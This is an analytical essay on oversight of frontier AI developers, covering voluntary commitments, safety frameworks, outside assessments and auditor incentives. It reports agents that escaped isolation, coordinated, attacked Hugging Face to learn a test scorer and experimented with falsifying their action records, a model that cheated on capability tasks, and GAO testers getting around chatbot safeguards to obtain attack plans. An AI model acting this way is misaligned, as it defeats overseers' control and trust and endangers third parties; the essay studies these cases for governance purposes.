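Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's eight commitments. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Three of these concern red-teaming: whether the company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover every risk the commitment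 lists.

A company earned a point only if its own public documents from before 2025 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple had the lowest score, 13%.

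| Commitment | Average score | Behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
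| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight companies used outside testers, and two covered every listed risk |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
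| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because Palantir scores zero on weight security in the paper's text but full marks in its tables.

Companies did best on commitments that required little of them or helped them sell their products. Unsurprisingly, all 16 described their models' abilities, since such descriptions are also advertising.

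The study's main limitation is that it scores only what companies disclose, and they had promised to publish evidence for just one of the eight commitments. A company could score zero for weight security because it guards its weights badly or because it sensibly keeps its defences secret. Secrecy is less likely to explain the low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a company that offers rewards wants people to know about them. If the researchers couldn't find a reward scheme, there probably wasn't one.

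High scores can be misleading too. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that had always tested its models would get the same credit as one that started because it had promised the White House it would.

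### How much the safety frameworks promise

A company can also keep its commitments easily if they require little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was Cohere's, at 8%.

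Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria describe an ideal and the field is young. But a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more than they do.

Much of the problem is vague wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so it is nearly impossible to show later that they broke a promise. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company violating its own framework. Independent checks inside the companies are also rare, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

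The grades depend heavily on what is being measured. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the Stelling grades, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in them.

The study identifies some clear failures. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although it had committed to sharing its evaluations.

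### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

Companies can rewrite a voluntary commitment instead of breaking it. For example, xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, released in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

Anthropic's case matters more, because its Responsible Scaling Policy was an early model for other companies' frameworks and contained an unusually firm pledge. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

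In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may build equally dangerous models.

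Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy provides for risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review, with rules on how to choose the reviewers and what access they get. These could give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop if a report describes a danger.

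Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, is less charitable in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He also credits the old policy with achievements including stronger safeguards at Anthropic and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the pledge did some good before Anthropic withdrew it.

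Anthropic at least made the change in public. It keeps its earlier policies on its website and offers marked-up comparisons for most revisions, though not for the February rewrite. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would be expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to drop it. A company could promise a year's notice before weakening its policy, but it could withdraw that promise too. Existing laws don't prevent this. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but developers there and in Illinois can openly lower their standards and then meet the lower ones.

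### Pauses without a legal order

The best evidence for voluntary oversight comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work although no law or court required it.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That month, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

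These decisions were expensive, especially shelving a flagship model, and they count against the view that developers will never put safety ahead of revenue. Anthropic paused some of its work about six months after it dropped its promise to pause, which shows that written pledges don't always predict what developers do.

But most of the restraint followed serious incidents. The companies decided when to resume, and outsiders had little basis for judging whether they were ready. OpenAI's two-week pause may have been long enough to fix the problems, or only as long as the company was willing to wait. Outsiders also don't know how often a company had good reason to pause but carried on.

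The companies also acted under political pressure. By then Illinois had passed its audit law and members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act, so a reckless developer risked stricter rules. The pauses show what companies do when regulation looks likely, and companies might show less restraint if Congress ruled out regulation.

Their disclosures deserve similar caution. Both companies publicly disclosed attacks by their own agents, which was embarrassing and useful. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret. California also requires incident reports, though in far less detail than OpenAI later published.

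### What investigators could see at OpenAI

OpenAI went beyond disclosure and invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions.

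OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add.

| Subject | What the investigators could examine | What was unavailable or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | Running the internal model that accounted for about 95% |
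| Dates | June 26 to July 13 | Secret message boards during training since May, and further intrusions into OpenAI's systems after July 13 |
| Causes | Whether the cybersecurity test contributed | How the behaviour arose in training |
| The company's response | Conversations with nine researchers | How well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work |

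Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps. Over the three visits, it increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI also said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the internal model after the incident, so it was not singling out METR.

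Still, the investigation didn't cover the questions that matter most for preventing another attack. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it couldn't run the main model or search its training data.

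OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it. Readers must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of whether it has fixed its security.

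OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the investigation's terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The need for an invitation also affected the investigators. METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour. But an investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about future invitations.

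### The chemical industry's experience

AI companies have made safety promises for only a few years, but the American chemical industry has made them for much longer. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time of the best-known study of the programme.

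In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using emissions data that US law requires factories to report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. This kept a large factory from looking worse than a small one merely because it produced more.

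Firms that polluted more than expected for their sector were more likely to join, and neither of King and Lenox's analyses found that membership sped up their improvement. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak.

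King and Lenox suggest that the programme gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because it was respected and outsiders had trouble telling good members from bad. The White House accord could have the same effect if customers treat every signatory as equally careful.

However, toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have put pressure on non-members too. The study measured only routine releases, so members may have done better in other areas, such as emergency planning.

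King and Lenox contrast the programme with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry. The nuclear operators' association inspects its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

From 2005 the chemical association required members to get outside certification, which makes the programme an unusually good test of what outside checks add. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities over the same years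 and finds no significant effect on accidents.

King is more optimistic. He writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The two later studies give little support to that view of Responsible Care, at least for emissions and accidents.

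One plausible reason is that the original codes listed practices for companies to adopt but set no targets for reducing emissions. If certifiers also checked for practices rather than emissions, a plant could pass and pollute as much as before. Adherence audits of AI developers might have just as little effect, so a government that wants outside checks to reduce harm should care about what the standard requires at least as much as whether the check is compulsory.

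### Which failures a mandate would fix

Companies fall short of their promises for at least three reasons, and a mandate would help with some much more than others.

Some commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues ask, for example, what would count as satisfactory progress on "protecting children". They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that a company has met it. A mandate would achieve this only if the government or someone else outside the company wrote the standard, though a voluntary commitment could also be this specific. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks, as in Illinois, could lead them to word those frameworks even more vaguely.

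Competition is the problem a mandate is best suited to fix, because a mandate would hold rivals to the same rule. Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pledge fit well with competition as the explanation, though a company has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors. A mandate would not remove pressure from rivals outside the law's reach.

Companies may also lack the capacity to do what they promised, and the framework scores give some indication of where this is the obstacle. For governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions, the median score is 20%, but a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75%. Since other companies already make these commitments, lower-scoring companies probably could too, and a law could reasonably require them to.

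A company that copied the best of its peers on risk analysis would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. A mandate could push developers to spend more on these problems, but it wouldn't solve them by a statutory deadline. A legislature can order developers to appoint a chief risk officer by March, but if it ordered them to calculate the chance that a model will escape human control, their answers at present would mostly be guesses.

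## Can an outside assessor tell whether a model is safe enough?

Requiring a model to pass a test before release makes sense only if unsafe models usually fail it and safe models usually pass. Outside assessors can already show that some models are dangerous in particular ways, but they find it much harder to show that a model is not dangerous.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Assessors are most reliable when they check whether a developer followed its own procedures, because they can compare its records with its promises. Their findings on this are usually sound, though the promises may be weak.

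Assessors can also establish that a model has a dangerous ability, since one clear success is enough. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network without help has shown that ability, even if it failed many times before.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a capable model can look harmless in a poor test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a near miss. Specialists from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported two serious flaws as harmless. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

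Repeating a test gives an assessor only limited assurance. If a model fails at a dangerous task 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. The calculation also assumes that the assessor's attempts resemble those of real attackers, which repetition can't guarantee.

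A tendency to misbehave is even harder to rule out than an ability. An assessor can tell a model to break into a network, but can't tell it to misbehave of its own accord, so the assessor has to create situations in which it might. There are too many possible situations to try them all. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that assessors can't trust test environments alone. Models may indeed behave differently when they recognise a test.

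Assessors can avoid part of this problem by asking what a model could do without being caught. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether the AI agents inside a company could do serious harm undetected, what internal incidents the company has had, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. An assessor might conclude that a model could misbehave but that the company's monitoring would stop it in time. This conclusion is easier to support than a claim that the model would never misbehave, but most of the evidence for it is inside the company.

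### Four levels of assurance

What an assessor can establish therefore depends heavily on access and time. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose range from a few weeks of testing one system to permanent monitoring of a whole company. They estimated the readiness dates below in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence it supports | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
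| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Finds dangers that standard tests bring out, but relies heavily on the company's statements | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; unredacted safety documents; staff interviews | Finds negligence and selective reporting in the areas sampled, but could miss sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
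| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; power to examine any system or decision | Would catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Would catch deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

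Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. When they wrote, they did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but stand to benefit from more of it.

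OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors offer some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, such as training data and conversations with engineers. But each assessor is studying a particular technical problem, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions.

An AAL-1 audit supports only modest conclusions. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an assessor who reports, after three weeks, that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This means only that a short search found nothing, but a hurried official might conclude that the model is safe.

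An audit can also describe one system accurately but give a misleading picture of the company. The assessor may test a well-protected public chatbot while staff use a more capable version with wider permissions. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm when the developer connects it to other software and lets it work alone for hours. Higher levels reduce these errors because the assessor looks at more of the company.

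Deeper access mainly protects against a company that hides things, but an honest company can also be wrong. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available techniques for making models behave as intended.

A legal requirement to pass would make the lower levels less reliable. At AAL-2, assessors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This is reasonable when the company has volunteered and little depends on the result. But the company would have much more to gain from deception if a bad result would keep its flagship model off the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest that higher levels may suit cases where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. AAL-3 therefore seems necessary if companies are required to pass, but they did not expect that level before 2027.

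### A result between 11 and 270 hours

Even measuring a model's general ability can go badly wrong. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is two hours if the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by breaking a task's rules to get credit for it. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

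| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours (95% confidence interval) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours (95% confidence interval) |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

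R&D World reports that METR had the model before its release and could read its raw reasoning, so poor access doesn't explain the problem. A shortage of long tasks contributed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Other models may cause similar trouble, since every model the UK AI Security Institute tested for cheating attempted it, according to CyberScoop.

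Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the limit by METR's standard method and far above it if cheating counted as success. Legislators could write either scoring rule into the law, but neither is obviously right, since a model may cheat because it can't do the task or because cheating is quicker.

METR still concluded that the model was not far above the state of the art, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to handle a broken measurement, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, and a developer whose product depended on the result could easily dispute the conclusion.

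The evaluation's one fairly clear finding was that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. So an assessor who fails to measure how capable a model is can still learn something worrying about its behaviour.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, without telling their developers. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators tried to get two of the chatbots, chosen at random, to give information that would help someone plan a mass-casualty bombing. They tried to get the other two to give information that would help someone plan an attack on the electrical grid.

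GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four chatbots provided such information, each in less than 12 hours. The tests triggered safeguards such as refusals or suspended accounts on every platform, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO withheld its prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

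The safeguards often worked. GAO sent one company's chatbot more than 300 prompts. According to the company's breakdown, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals, and many of the rest steered the user towards something less harmful. But an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous requests and each request is independent, someone who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

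The companies raised several fair objections. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not compared its results with what people could do without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure "uplift", the extra help AI provides. GAO wrote that many of the details were already on the internet. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO also wrote that AI completed plans in hours that could have taken weeks or months. This is plausible, but GAO did not measure the difference, which it said was outside the scope of its work. A better test would give the same task to two groups of similar people, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and compare their plans.

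OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. The investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, so the quality of a plan may have been partly their own work.

GAO also agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not show which chatbot was safest. Repeated trials make comparison easier. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from late 2025 in which chatbots gave simulated attackers "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time on average. Perplexity gave it every time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases.

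The companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI sent its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses and reported that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this.

### Testing without the developer's consent

A covert tester sees how a product responds to an ordinary customer. The developer can't prepare for the test, choose the questions or supply a version of the model with unusually strict safeguards. GAO's tests are therefore strong evidence that the safeguards on four leading chatbots did not reliably stop a determined user in spring 2026. Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

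Covert tests reveal much less about what happens inside the company. The tester can't access unreleased models, switch off the safeguards to see what a model can do without them, or check whether thieves could copy the weights. Sometimes the tester can't interpret the company's response. Two companies removed parts of GAO's chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

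Secrecy can also make problems harder to fix. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason not to publish its methods, but an assessor who works with the developer can share methods privately before release.

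Covert tests of commercial products also happen too late to inform the decision to release a model, so they are better suited to checking whether a released model's safeguards still work. The experts Krywko interviewed disagree about how much to rely on such checks. Chiodo wants assessors to sample what models do outside formal tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't help assessors anticipate new problems.

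GAO's results show that it is hard to set a pass mark. If a model failed whenever a determined tester got past its safeguards, all four chatbots would have failed. A usable standard has to specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand and how much more help than a search engine a model may give. GAO's tests provide some evidence on effort but very little on extra help.

### How many cleared models would be unsafe

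A fairly accurate test can still clear many unsafe models. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, and 10% of them are unsafe by whatever standard the law sets. The test misses 30% of the unsafe models (false clearance) and fails 5% of the safe ones (false refusal).

Of the 100 unsafe models, the test rejects 70 and clears 30. Of the 900 safe models, it clears 855 and rejects 45. In total, it clears 885 models, of which 30 (3.4%) are unsafe, and rejects 115, of which 45 (39%) are safe.

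More generally, let *u* be the share of submitted models that are unsafe, *m* the share of unsafe models that the test misses, and *r* the share of safe models that it refuses. The share of cleared models that are unsafe is:

*u* × *m* / (*u* × *m* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*))

The results change a good deal with the assumptions.

| Submitted models that are unsafe | Unsafe models missed | Safe models refused | Cleared models that are unsafe | Refused models that are safe |
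|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 3.4% | 39% |
| 1% | 30% | 5% | 0.3% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 11.9% | 14% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% | 7.6% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 1.5% | 71% |

In the original example, 10% of submitted models are unsafe, compared with 3.4% of those that pass the test. This is a large improvement, but about one cleared model in 30 is still unsafe. If only 1% of submitted models are unsafe, most refusals are mistakes, and officials would probably face strong pressure to relax the test. The stricter pass mark in the last row lets through 10 unsafe models instead of 30, but refuses 225 safe ones instead of 45.

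These figures assume that each model gets one attempt. If a developer can resubmit an unsafe model without changing it, and each attempt is independent, the model has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.7³). The share of cleared models that are unsafe would then rise to about 7%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a test that misses a problem once tends to miss it again. Still, the law should require failed attempts to stay on record and developers to explain what they changed before trying again.

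The larger problem is that nobody knows how often assessors are wrong. Assessors rarely learn that they have cleared an unsafe model, because it may never be used by the person or in the situation that would lead to a disaster. Researchers could estimate the miss rate by hiding dangerous abilities in some test models and counting how many the assessors find. But the estimate would cover only the kinds of danger that the researchers thought to hide.

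### Whether immature methods are a reason to wait

Some people conclude from these weaknesses that governments should wait for better tests before requiring anything. Others think governments should require access for assessors now and add pass marks later, when the tests are good enough to justify them.

The argument for waiting is persuasive if the alternative is a general requirement to prove that a model is safe. METR is an experienced assessor and had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its estimates differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating. Blocking or clearing a model based on such estimates would be close to arbitrary.

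But the same evidence is a weak reason not to require access. Finding a danger before release is useful even if the test misses others. Developers have already fixed problems that government testers found.

Waiting also makes sense only if testing methods will catch up with the models, and METR's experience is not encouraging. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable. If models keep improving faster than the tests, a government that waits for mature methods could have the least oversight when the models are most dangerous.

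Requiring access first has problems too. A badly written access rule could achieve very little. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Brundage and colleagues add that assessors need enough computing power, and test environments that the developer can't observe, since a developer that sees the tests can train its model to pass them. Even with good access, an assessor might find a serious danger and have no power to stop the release. Legislators might also never add the pass marks.

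One compromise would be to block a model only when an assessor has demonstrated a serious danger. For example, if an assessor showed that a model could break into well-defended networks without help, a second team reproduced the result, and the developer's safeguards failed to prevent such break-ins, the developer would have to fix the problem before release. An inconclusive result like METR's would not block a release.

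Such a rule would miss many unsafe models but refuse few safe ones. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose it missed 70% of the unsafe models and refused 1% of the safe ones. It would stop 30 unsafe models and nine safe ones, and 7.3% of the models it cleared would be unsafe. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on how harmful the unsafe models are.

The compromise also gives developers a reason to make assessments weak, since an assessor who finds nothing can't block anything. It would need firm access rules and assessors independent enough to investigate thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Adding this rule would prevent a developer from getting its model cleared by withholding access.

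Legislators could add stricter pass marks one danger at a time. They might require that different assessors using a given test reach similar results on the same model and find most of the abilities that researchers have hidden in test models. Tests of whether a laboratory can contain an AI agent may meet this standard years before tests of whether a model tends to deceive people.

The compromise works badly for open-weight models because developers can't recall them. A legislature could reasonably block the most capable open-weight releases when the evidence is inconclusive, and accept that this will sometimes keep a safe model from the public.

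## Who should choose, pay and license the assessors?

A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor can also replace it, which gives the assessor a financial reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Even a nonprofit that charges nothing would feel this pressure, because it needs a developer's permission to study unreleased models.

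METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how far this dependence can go. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied free credits, and The Next Web reports that METR used them to investigate with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. There is no sign that this changed the findings, but readers have to take more on trust than if METR had used another company's model.

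### How a mandate can make the conflict worse

When oversight is voluntary, a developer usually pays for an assessment to convince someone, such as a customer or an insurer. A report from a notoriously lenient assessor won't convince anybody, so the developer has some reason to hire a respected one. A legal requirement can remove that reason if any qualified assessor's signature satisfies it, because the developer can then look for the cheapest and least demanding one. The law also guarantees demand for assessments, and assessors can win more of that work by being lenient.

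The temptation grows if the developer has to pass the audit. Suppose an annual audit costs $3 million and failing it would delay a product that earns $50 million a week. The developer can offer a friendly assessor the prospect of ten years' work, worth $30 million, at no extra cost, because it has to buy the audits anyway.

A shortage of assessors partly offsets this. If only three organisations qualify and all of them are busy, a developer can't easily replace a strict one. But a mandate needs more assessors to work well, and each new one makes it easier for developers to shop around, unless someone else chooses the assessor.

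### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when companies don't choose their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the order followed a lawsuit by farmers over waste dumped in an irrigation canal. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

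The court's safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. The system still failed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

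The researchers worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants, starting in 2009. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
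| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

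Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and roughly 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from better incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports exposed the dirtiest plants to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded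 the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomize them. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding.

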